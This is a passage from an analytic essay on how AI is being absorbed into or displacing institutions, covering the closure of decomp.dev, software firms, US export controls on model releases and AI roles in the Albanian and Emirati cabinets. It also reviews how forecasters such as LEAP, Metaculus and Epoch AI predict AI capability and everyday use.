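By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to decompile video games. *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), by the technology site TechSpot, explains that the work suits AI agents because they can automatically check every attempt against the original game. An agent can therefore try thousands of versions without a person checking them. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked these projects, announced it was closing. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts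 Down...* (2026), the site said that AI had broken the community side of the work.

Whether this is displacement or loss of function depends on what the community was for. If its purpose was to produce source code, AI has displaced it, and people who want old games to survive are better off. But volunteers also came to learn a difficult craft and solve puzzles with others who cared about the work, and AI does not replace that shared activity. Hartzog and Silbey worry that AI isolates people, and their concern fits this part of the case well, even though they were writing about courts, universities and the press.

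The volunteers had none of the protections that doctors have. Nobody needed a licence to join in, a budget to buy the tools or a manager's approval to work in a new way, and there were no customers who might have stayed loyal. One person with an AI subscription could finish a project that others had worked on for years, and the others could object only by leaving.

### Software companies

If AI lets newcomers replace incumbents, established software companies should be among the first to lose business, because a new software firm needs no factory and technology employees use AI more than those in any other industry. According to Gallup, 44 percent of technology employees used AI daily in August 2026. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI, but so were larger ones.

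Investors have treated AI as a serious threat to software and data companies. Shares in these companies fell sharply in early February 2026 after Anthropic released additions to its Claude agent for legal work and other office tasks. By October, 404 Media was reporting that people had used AI to write mostly functional copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products.

Neither of these developments shows that customers have left. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors have been wrong about technology before. A working copy of Word shows that writing the program has become cheap, but a large company also pays Microsoft for security updates, technical support and confidence that a file will open properly on a client's computer. The copies may also infringe copyright, and few companies would move 10,000 employees onto a product that a court might ban if Microsoft or Adobe sued.

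Some newcomers have grown quickly, but mainly in markets that AI created. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, passed $1 billion in yearly revenue in November 2025, about three years after its founding. Cursor competes with Microsoft's coding assistant, Copilot, but hardly anyone paid much for this kind of help before AI, so most of Anysphere's revenue was not taken from older companies.

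The clearest losses have come where a chatbot does the whole job. Chegg sold students answers to homework questions, and in October 2025 it said it would cut 45 percent of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in traffic from Google. Chatbots displaced its service, since students still get their answers. The case resembles newspapers' loss of classified advertising, because the general chatbots that took the business were not built to compete with Chegg.

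Established software companies could also lose sales without any new competitor. If AI agents make programming cheap enough, a firm might build its own scheduling tool instead of renting one, and the lost sale would not appear in a rival's revenue. The best evidence would be a comparison of renewal rates and prices between products that are easy to copy and products that hold years of a customer's records. If renewal rates and prices held up equally well for both, AI would not yet be doing much to displace software firms.

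All these changes concern organisations. Anysphere, like Microsoft, has shareholders, managers and employees, so the firm as an institution looks much the same whichever of them wins.

### Export controls on AI models

The US government gained considerable influence over AI companies in 2026 without a new law from Congress. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

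In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice, with many questions still open (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A company can decline to join a voluntary framework, but one that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to join.

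Export controls let the government require a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. They were already a familiar tool for limiting the spread of weapons technology and, more recently, advanced chips. Within weeks, the government had applied them to advanced AI as well. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because officials used existing rules for a different purpose.

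This fits poorly with both of the main predictions about speed. A single department could act under rules already in force, although institutions that need new laws and procedures may well take years to change. The government was also able to stop one of the leading companies from selling its products, whereas Hammond expected governments to weaken because companies would adopt AI faster than officials could. This success may not extend far, because officials can telephone the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, but not the millions of people who run AI agents or download open models.

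Power over releases also moved towards the president's administration and away from Congress and the public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still keeping the details secret in early November. If companies don't know the standard, they cannot easily show a court that the government has treated them unfairly. An administration could use such a system to keep dangerous models off the market, or to favour companies that supported it. Public evidence doesn't yet show how the administration has used the system, so it is too early to call this entrenchment.

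### An AI minister and an AI adviser

Two governments have given AI a formal place at the top of the state. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella began as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the state's website. Rama promised that it would eventually rid public contracts of corruption.

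Diella has less power than its title suggests. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still answers for what it does. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Even if Diella came to choose the winners of contracts, officials would still decide what to buy and what to ask of bidders. Corruption often enters at that point, since officials can write requirements that only one company can meet, which settles the result even if the bids are judged honestly.

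In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. As an adviser, the system has no vote. It can analyse proposals and brief ministers, as civil servants already do, and the ministers can ignore it.

In both cases, existing institutions have absorbed AI, since the old offices and procedures remain. An AI system's title is a poor guide to how much it decides. The computers in the Dutch student grants office had no title, but they decided who received money. In Albania and the Emirates, it would be more useful to know how often ministers overrule the AI systems and who can change the systems' instructions.

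### Where change came fastest

| Case | Outcome so far | Whose consent did it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Office work in most firms | Absorption | Employees and managers |
| Prescriptions in Utah | Absorption, with AI taking over some simple decisions | State regulators |
| decomp.dev | Displacement of the volunteers' work, loss of their community | Nobody's |
| Homework answers at Chegg | Displacement | Students |
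| Control of model releases | Absorption through old powers | The Commerce Department |
| AI in the cabinets of Albania and the Emirates | Absorption, largely in name | Heads of government |

Change came fastest where few people had to agree to it. A hobbyist needed no permission, a student could close one website and open another, and the Commerce Department already had legal authority. The office workers in Bick and colleagues' survey can also start using AI on their own, which helps explain why so many have. But redesigning a job requires colleagues, managers and sometimes regulators to change together, and there is much less sign of that happening. The cases therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what slows institutions better than they support a fixed timetable of decades.

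The evidence on firms would also look like this shortly before a rapid change. A survey of factory owners in 1905 would likewise have found electric motors in use but few effects. More capable AI would not by itself produce such a change in firms, but new companies that organised their work around AI agents might. Surveys of executives would probably detect the change only after established firms had begun to lose customers.

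Two of the cases fit the theories badly. Economists' accounts of displacement involve a competitor who offers customers a better deal, but decomp.dev had no customers or competitors. AI did the work so well that there was little reason for people to do it together. Other voluntary institutions, such as open-source software projects and online encyclopaedias, could be vulnerable for the same reason, because they depend partly on people enjoying the work.

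The American control of model releases is also hard to classify as displacement or entrenchment. The state gained power, but only over a few companies and through export controls, which it had held for decades. The companies kept their models and customers, and Anthropic's withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. A court could restrict this use of export controls, or a future president could abandon it, as quickly as it began. Congress could instead write it into law, and companies would then need the government's permission for each new model long after the officials who improvised the system had left.

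## How do forecasters picture everyday use of AI?

Several groups of forecasters have estimated how much people will use AI over the next five to fifteen years. The most systematic estimates come from LEAP, the panel that also forecast how many large economies would be authoritarian in 2040.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its panel of AI experts roughly once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. At least one of them was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

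Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists give a probability for an event and usually three numbers for a quantity. The first is a median, which they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The other two are the ends of a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. Most questions come with a recent figure for comparison and a rule, written in advance, for deciding the answer. For example, the share of work hours in which people use AI will come from a later edition of a particular study, and the institute has named a fallback in case nobody publishes one. Experts earn about $167 a survey. The institute also gives prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which panelists do best by stating what they believe.

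The panel does not perfectly represent the experts the institute invited. Twenty-eight percent of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8 percent of participants but 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as enthusiasm about AI, which may make people more willing to answer questions about it every month.

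Experts from different fields rarely disagreed much as groups, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues could compare, and more in 21 percent. Experts differed unusually widely from the other two groups on driverless taxis. The median expert expected them to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from about 0.27 percent in late 2024. The median superforecaster expected 8 percent and the median member of the public 12 percent.

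### Hours of work with AI

The median expert expected generative AI to assist 8 percent of American work hours by the end of 2027 and 18 percent by the end of 2030. The public's median for 2030 was 10 percent.

Accounts of this forecast use different baselines. Krohn's *Odds of AGI by 2040?* (2025) puts the current share at about 2 percent, so 18 percent would be a ninefold increase. Murphy and colleagues' summary puts the share at 4.1 percent in November 2024, so the increase would be a little more than fourfold. Both figures come from the same research on American workers. Panelists saw the 2 percent figure, which came from an early version of the paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint.

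The lower baseline may have influenced the forecasts. A panelist who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 18 percent from a baseline of 2 percent and 37 percent from a baseline of 4.1 percent. A panelist who imagined an office in 2030 would have answered 18 percent with either baseline. The forecast is therefore safer to read as a level than as a growth rate. The Harvard tracker's figure for August 2026 was 5.3 percent, so the share would have to grow by about half in sixteen months to reach the forecast for 2027.

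One panelist pointed out a deeper problem with counting hours of AI-assisted work. If AI cuts the work on a brief from five hours to half an hour, it is unclear whether to count half an hour or five hours. If AI replaces the worker, there are no hours left to count. Suppose ten accountants each work 40 hours a week and use AI for half of those hours, so the assisted share is 50 percent. If AI then prepares the accounts alone, and the firm keeps two accountants who only talk to clients, the assisted share falls to zero even though AI does much more of the firm's work.

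### Companionship and the price of giving AI up

The median expert in LEAP expected 10 percent of American adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day in 2027, 15 percent in 2030 and 30 percent in 2040. The public's median for 2040 was 20 percent. Panelists who gave high forecasts cited loneliness and how easy phones and other devices make it to chat briefly with AI at any time. One panelist who gave a lower forecast suggested that the market might be about as large as the market for therapy, which they estimated at a quarter of adults.

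The baseline was 6 percent, from a July 2025 poll that let respondents decide what counted as companionship. The rule for settling the question also accepts polls about emotional support or social interaction, which could produce higher figures. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI, though not necessarily every day. The 2030 forecast could therefore come true because of a poll's wording, without much change in how people live.

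In June and July 2026, panelists forecast how much American chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected an average of about $450 in 2026. They expected $1,500 a month in 2030, or about $18,000 a year, if AI progress is rapid. Experiments in 2019 found a similar value for search engines, about $17,530 a year, although they used different methods.

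An average of this kind can differ greatly from the typical user's figure. If nine people would give up AI for $50 a month and a tenth wanted $4,050, the average would be $450. Panelists noted that a minority of heavy users would probably largely determine the average. They also expected global life satisfaction to stay nearly flat until 2040, however fast AI improved, partly because financial crises and the Covid-19 pandemic had barely changed it.

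### Cautious and bold experts

The experts' forecasts vary widely around the medians. The table shows the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Forecast | Cautious quarter | Median | Bold quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours with AI, 2027 | 5% or less | 8% | 15% or more |
| Work hours with AI, 2030 | 9% or less | 18% | 30% or more |
| Adults using AI daily for companionship, 2030 | 11% or less | 15% | 25% or more |
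| Adults using AI daily for companionship, 2040 | 16% or less | 30% | 40% or more |

The tenth of experts with the highest forecasts expected AI to assist more than 40 percent of work hours in 2030. Individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounts for about half of the total variation in the forecasts for that year.

Much of the dispute about AI at work concerns organisations, as does much of the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics. Some bold panelists thought AI was already good enough and would spread because companies such as Microsoft and Google were building it into software people already use. Cautious panelists replied that most organisations change slowly and that plumbers and bartenders have little use for generative AI.

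The panel has since come to expect a somewhat larger overall impact from AI. In the spring of 2026 it again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average level they expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

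These shifts are small. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. In 2026, the average expert gave a 35 percent chance that AI will be transformative by 2040, meaning level 9 or 10 on the scale. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so two panelists could both choose level 9 even if one expected universities to disappear and the other expected them to flourish.

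### The scenario question

In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert forecast 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid. Murphy and colleagues' report originally presented the 23 percent as the chance of rapid progress.

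On the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal objected that a forecast of how people will vote is different from a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance of happening. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 26 percent of the panel to choose it (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). A colleague who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks a quarter of the panel is easily impressed and will choose "rapid" anyway, would answer 25 percent. Their answers are almost the same even though they disagree about whether rapid progress could happen.

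Some panelists probably misread the question as well, since the descriptions ran to more than three pages. One superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question's design. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so the institute could not score a direct forecast of the pace, but it can count votes. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, and suggested asking for both a direct probability and something the institute could score, which seems a better design. The 23 percent figure is a poor guide to what experts believe, but the forecasts about work and companionship do not depend on it.

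Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the voting problem, also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so a panelist who expected less had no suitable option. This objection is now stronger for robots than for software, because AI agents already complete programming jobs as long as those in the slow scenario. Later surveys avoid the voting problem by having panelists forecast what would happen to incomes or health under the slow scenario, and then under the rapid one.

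### Growth and jobs

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same approach for the American economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results in March 2026, and the paper also appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

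On average, economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. Their overall median forecast, which accounts for the chance they gave each pace of AI progress, was economic growth of 2.5 percent a year around both 2030 and 2050, close to the recent rate. If progress was rapid, they expected 3.3 percent around 2030 and 3.5 percent around 2050, while the AI specialists expected 5.3 percent by 2050. The economists' rapid-progress forecast implies an economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast does.

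The economists forecast the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. They expected an ageing population to reduce it even if AI contributed little. Their median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55 percent if it is rapid, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Under rapid progress, they also expected care and service workers to make up 57 percent of the labour force by 2050, up from 46 percent.

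These medians are cautious, but the economists were far from certain. Their combined answers give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from views of how soon it would arrive. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to spread. Their forecasts therefore depend heavily on the assumption that firms will adopt AI about as slowly.

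The sample is small for such a broad subject. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey.

### Daily use at work

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, 41 forecasters have considered the question *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*. Their discussion suggests the share could be higher because software increasingly has AI built in, but lower if people stop thinking of familiar tools as AI or if AI displaces the workers who rely on it most. One forecaster argued that if AI followed the path of the personal computer, 30 percent of workers would use it daily by 2030.

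A separate Metaculus question, *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, has a much higher estimate, 71.4 percent for 2029. Gallup put the share at 12 percent in autumn 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and 16 percent in August 2026. The Metaculus estimate comes from only 12 forecasters, so it deserves little weight, but it is compatible with LEAP's forecast for hours. If 71 percent of workers used AI every day, for an average of a quarter of their working time, AI would assist about 18 percent of all hours.

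In Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, 15 forecasters estimated that AI will do the whole job of just under 10 percent of workers in 2030. Yet Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows total American employment falling by only 0.5 percent by 2030 and 4 percent by 2035. Both forecasts could be right if most of the workers AI replaced found other jobs. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the hub's forecast of growing pressure on people at the start of their careers. Law firms and hospitals train their future experts in junior jobs, so a fall in those jobs could change a profession long before it showed up in total employment.

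### Pictures in words

Written descriptions can cover changes that are hard to capture in statistics. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center collected more than 150 essays by experts on how AI would change life by 2040. One contributor, writing in November 2023, expected longer lives, better preventive medicine, more robots in elderly care and daily contact with AI in most jobs. Workers might get a shorter week or closer surveillance, depending on what governments and employers did.

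That essay also predicts that learning will feel very different, even if classrooms and universities look "superficially structurally similar". Such schools could have absorbed AI successfully or lost their function, depending on whether pupils still learn to think for themselves, which the essay names as a concern. It expects less change in politics, and considers a move away from capitalism or the end of authoritarian rule in whole countries unlikely.

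In LEAP's rapid scenario, by 2030 AI systems do years of research in weeks, outperform every freelance programmer and run companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Robots do many household chores faster and more reliably than most people, and driverless taxis can go wherever a competent driver could. AI also writes novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. In the version that Karger and colleagues used, it negotiates the book contract too, which implies that publishers still exist.

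The scenario includes such details for good reason. They show what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it, and a prize or a chief executive's job gives readers a familiar standard. But a reader who takes the scenario as a picture of society will see today's institutions with a more capable worker in each role. Hammond's scenario is bolder about institutions, since parents leave state schools and companies take their disputes to AI arbitrators, but much of it would be harder to score for accuracy.

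| Forecast or scenario | Institutions it assumes will exist | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours with AI, in Murphy and colleagues | Paid jobs with regular hours | AI does the work without an employee |
| Daily companionship, in Murphy and colleagues | None in particular | Clubs or churches lose members |
| Growth and participation in work, in Karger and colleagues | Paid employment and markets | People keep their jobs, but AI runs the firm |
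| Daily use by workers, on Metaculus | Employers and jobs | Employers redesign jobs around AI |
| Life in 2040, in the essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center | Schools, universities, jobs, capitalism and present political systems | Private services take over public functions |
| LEAP's rapid scenario, in Murphy and colleagues | Companies, publishers, prizes, factories and private homes | People stop needing some of these |

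### Why forecasters count users

Most of these pictures concern how much people will use AI within existing jobs, schools and clinics. They can leave out AI use outside those institutions, as a LEAP question about education shows. Panelists forecast what share of the school week, about 28 hours of lessons, American pupils would spend using AI tools. Murphy and colleagues dropped the question from their analysis because many panelists had misunderstood it. The question also excluded children who left school to learn from an AI tutor at home, because they would have no school week.

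A strong reason to ask about use anyway is that researchers can score the answers. If one expert predicts that AI will transform education and another predicts that it won't, both can claim in 2030 to have been right. A survey can show who was closer if one forecasts that people will use AI for 10 percent of work hours and the other forecasts 30 percent. Murphy and colleagues hope to learn whether people who are accurate about the next year or two also make better forecasts about the distant future. To test this, they need many questions with clear answers, and polling companies already publish counts of users.

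Questions about an institution's form are harder to write because people first have to agree on what the institution is for. LEAP's scenario question also shows how a broad judgement can become confusing when researchers try to make it scorable. But some changes of form can already be measured simply. LEAP's forecasts of authoritarian governments and driverless taxis concern who is in charge or who does the job. The United States also counts school enrollment, which panelists could forecast as easily as the hours pupils spend with AI.

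## Why are forecasts of ordinary AI uses often judged too modest?

Forecasts can underestimate what a technology will be able to do, how much people will use it, or what form that use will take. Critics who call forecasts of everyday AI too modest often fail to distinguish these mistakes. A Victorian forecaster, for example, could have thought that the telephone would never carry a voice beyond the next town, that only a few thousand people would want one, or that it would replace messenger boys and change nothing else. Forecasters have done badly on capability and reasonably well so far on use, but hardly anyone has tested their forecasts of the form that use takes.

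### What AI can do

In late 2025, LEAP's panel forecast how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 percent.

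The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. In effect, the median expert expected AI to solve two problems in 2026 and five by 2030. A single lucky answer raises the score by almost 7 percentage points, so the result is a noisy measure of programming ability. Even so, one new model made a gain that the panel had expected to take five years.

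Mathematics brought a bigger surprise. In a survey conducted in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert said 60 percent. The most confident quarter of experts said at least 81 percent, and the least confident quarter said 30 percent or less. In November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

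The proof is consistent with a forecast of 60 percent, but its timing counts against the forecast. If the median expert thought a solution equally likely in every year to 2040, the forecast implied only about a 7 percent chance of one in the first fourteen months, and even less if the expert expected AI to keep improving. The panel was also cautious about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23 percent of experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated.

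Older forecasts erred in the same direction. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on global risks took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the probabilities they had given to the results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
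| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four errors stem from the same advance in language models, so they are not independent. Anyone who failed to foresee that advance in 2022 was bound to get most of the table wrong.

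Forecasting over a shorter period helps, but even short-range forecasts can be too modest. METR measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, where length is the time a human expert would need. When LEAP asked experts about this measure on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

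Another group's one-year forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who had forecast the best AI results of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were too low on a test of using a computer (60 percent forecast, 72.6 actual) and on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82), and too high on a test of fixing software faults (88 against 80.9). They were also much more bullish than most experts, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some forecasters habitually underestimate AI, then, but not all do, and people who expect very rapid progress can be well calibrated about the next year and still be wrong about 2030.

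### How much people use it

Forecasters do not appear to have made the same mistake about use, since people are not working with AI far more than LEAP expected. The panel's median forecasts were that people would use AI in 8 percent of American work hours by the end of 2027 and 18 percent by the end of 2030. The measured share rose from about 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 6.3 percent in May 2026, then fell to 5.3 percent in August.

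If the share keeps growing at the yearly rate measured from November 2024 to August, it will reach about 6 percent at the end of 2027 and 10 percent at the end of 2030. With the rate measured only up to May, before the summer fall, it will reach about 10 percent and 23 percent. Both of LEAP's forecasts lie inside these ranges, so they look about right so far. The ranges are wide and the 2024 figure is rough, but they don't suggest that the experts' forecasts were much too low.

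Forecasts of spending on AI support the critics better. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. With hindsight, it should have been about $6.4 billion. But even if forecasters had started there and assumed that revenue would triple, the high end of what many of them had in mind, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

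Revenue and hours of assisted work can diverge because a company that runs AI agents all night pays for the computing, but none of that time counts as an employee's assisted work. Forecasters may have been roughly right about how widely people would use AI and still have underestimated how heavily a few customers would use it. They also overestimated public concern about AI. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

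Driverless taxis show how quickly sceptical judgments about the use of AI can become outdated. In January 2024, after the authorities had ordered some of these cars off the streets, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". Cruise, one of the two main operators, later closed, but the other, Waymo, was serving five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

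### A new tool in an old arrangement

A third criticism is that people picture AI as a better tool for what they already do, and so miss arrangements that would make those tasks unnecessary.

Pete Koomen, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, made this case about software in *AI Horseless Carriages* (Koomen, 2025). His example is Gmail's email-drafting feature. He asked it to tell his boss that his daughter had flu and he would not be coming to the office. The draft was polite, formal and nothing like his own emails. Worse, his request was longer than the email he would have written, so using the tool took longer than writing the email himself.

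Koomen blames bad AI-written emails on the tool's design, though many users would conclude that AI cannot write good emails yet. The model follows a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that applies to every request, and Google writes this prompt and keeps it secret. When Koomen wrote his own, describing himself as a busy father who prefers one-line emails, a small, cheap model produced almost exactly what he wanted.

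Even a perfect draft would save Koomen little time, because a one-line email takes about as long to request as to write. He would rather have an agent that reads his mail, archives what he doesn't need, flags what is urgent and prepares replies. With access to other software, it could also book appointments and pay bills. He compares Gmail's drafting feature to a steam carriage of 1803, whose designer put an engine on a horse-drawn carriage but kept the wooden seats and left out suspension. A passenger would have had good reason to prefer a horse, but would have been wrong to conclude that engines had no future in transport.

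Readers found weaknesses in the example. One, in the comments on Slashdot's *YC Partner Argues Most AI Apps Are Currently 'Horseless Carriages'* (2025), noted that email programs have long had filters, and that a prompt precise enough to replace them might be no easier to write. That is fair for sorting newsletters, but a filter cannot judge whether a stranger's request for advice deserves an answer. Another reader, a4isms, who used to write software for managing newspapers' classified advertisements, thought Koomen had gone only halfway, because he would still be reading and writing emails, just faster. In the 1990s, desktop publishing changed how people produced newspapers and magazines, but email and the web brought a bigger change by doing away with much of the paper.

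The second objection, that the task itself may disappear, applies to most forecasts of everyday AI. A prediction that 60 percent of teachers will use AI to mark essays could be too low, but it could also be irrelevant if schools stop setting essays because pupils no longer write them themselves. Likewise, two people's agents might agree on a meeting without producing an email for either person to read.

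The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the best-known account of such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a chapter of which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). A "failure of nerve" happens when people have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what they imply. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. A "failure of imagination" happens when people don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever know what the stars were made of, but the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from their light, soon proved him wrong.

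Clarke later used "failure of imagination" more loosely. In a talk at the California Institute of Technology around 1970, he told of the chief engineer of the British post office, who said that Americans needed the telephone but the British had "plenty of messenger boys". The engineer had all the facts about the telephone but could not picture businesses and families organising themselves around it. This looser sense fits forecasts of AI's form. Low forecasts of AI's ability in 2025 look more like failures of nerve, since benchmark scores had been rising for years.

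Organisations can make the same mistake as forecasters. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (Wolfe, Choe and Kidd, 2025) calls it "paradigmatic lock-in". The paper argues that companies use AI to help individuals with tasks, automate existing processes or replace staff, all of which leave the old model of work in place. A customer service chatbot, for example, may first draft replies for employees, then handle whole categories of questions and finally replace a tier of staff, without anyone asking what customer service should now look like.

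The paper is theoretical, and one of its three authors is head of engineering at Avanade, an IT consultancy. It starts from a report that 95 percent of companies see no measurable profit from AI, but unreliable tools or a slow start would explain that equally well. Bick and colleagues' finding that AI use is "widespread but shallow" is better evidence that few employers have rebuilt jobs around it. But if companies do confine AI to old ways of working, forecasts that assume they will keep doing so will be right for as long as they do. Modest forecasts of electrification would likewise have been right for two or three decades, because factory owners fitted electric motors to their old shafts.

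### Why new uses are hard to foresee

A new use often depends on changes outside the technology. In his talk, Clarke recalled that people expected little of the first cars because there were no roads outside the cities. Someone in 1900 would have needed to foresee a vast programme of road building to foresee the modern car. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of the computer by the 1820s, but engineers could not make cogs precisely enough to build his machine, and practical computers came only with electronics in the 1940s.

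Modest forecasts can be reasonable even for someone with plenty of imagination. If a new use of AI needs five independent changes, each with an even chance of happening, the use itself has about a 3 percent chance. If a forecaster can think of 20 possible new uses, each with an independent 10 percent chance, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will arrive. But because each one is unlikely, a list of the most probable uses will contain only familiar ones, and it will probably be incomplete.

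Forecasters also cannot foresee many uses. The roboticist Brooks (2017) gives the example of GPS, which the American military developed to aim bombs. It now synchronizes the electricity grid, guides the planting of seeds and records which side of the street a runner is on. To foresee these uses, its designers would have had to imagine receivers small and cheap enough to put in a watch, and then what people would do with them. Fiction writers, who are free to invent anything, do little better. In *Star Trek* series from the 1980s and 1990s, the crews of far-future spaceships carry large files from room to room by hand. Kautz, in *The one sure prediction*, slides for an AI conference, concludes that people rarely envision what actually happens "as even one of the possible futures".

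If somebody described the right use, few people would believe it. The writer Kevin Kelly calls this the futurist's dilemma on his blog, The Technium: "Any believable prediction will be wrong. Any correct prediction will be unbelievable." Clarke's example is the atomic bomb. A physicist of 1890 would have laughed at the idea that bringing two pieces of metal together could release as much energy as thousands of tons of coal, and could have given precise reasons for rejecting it.

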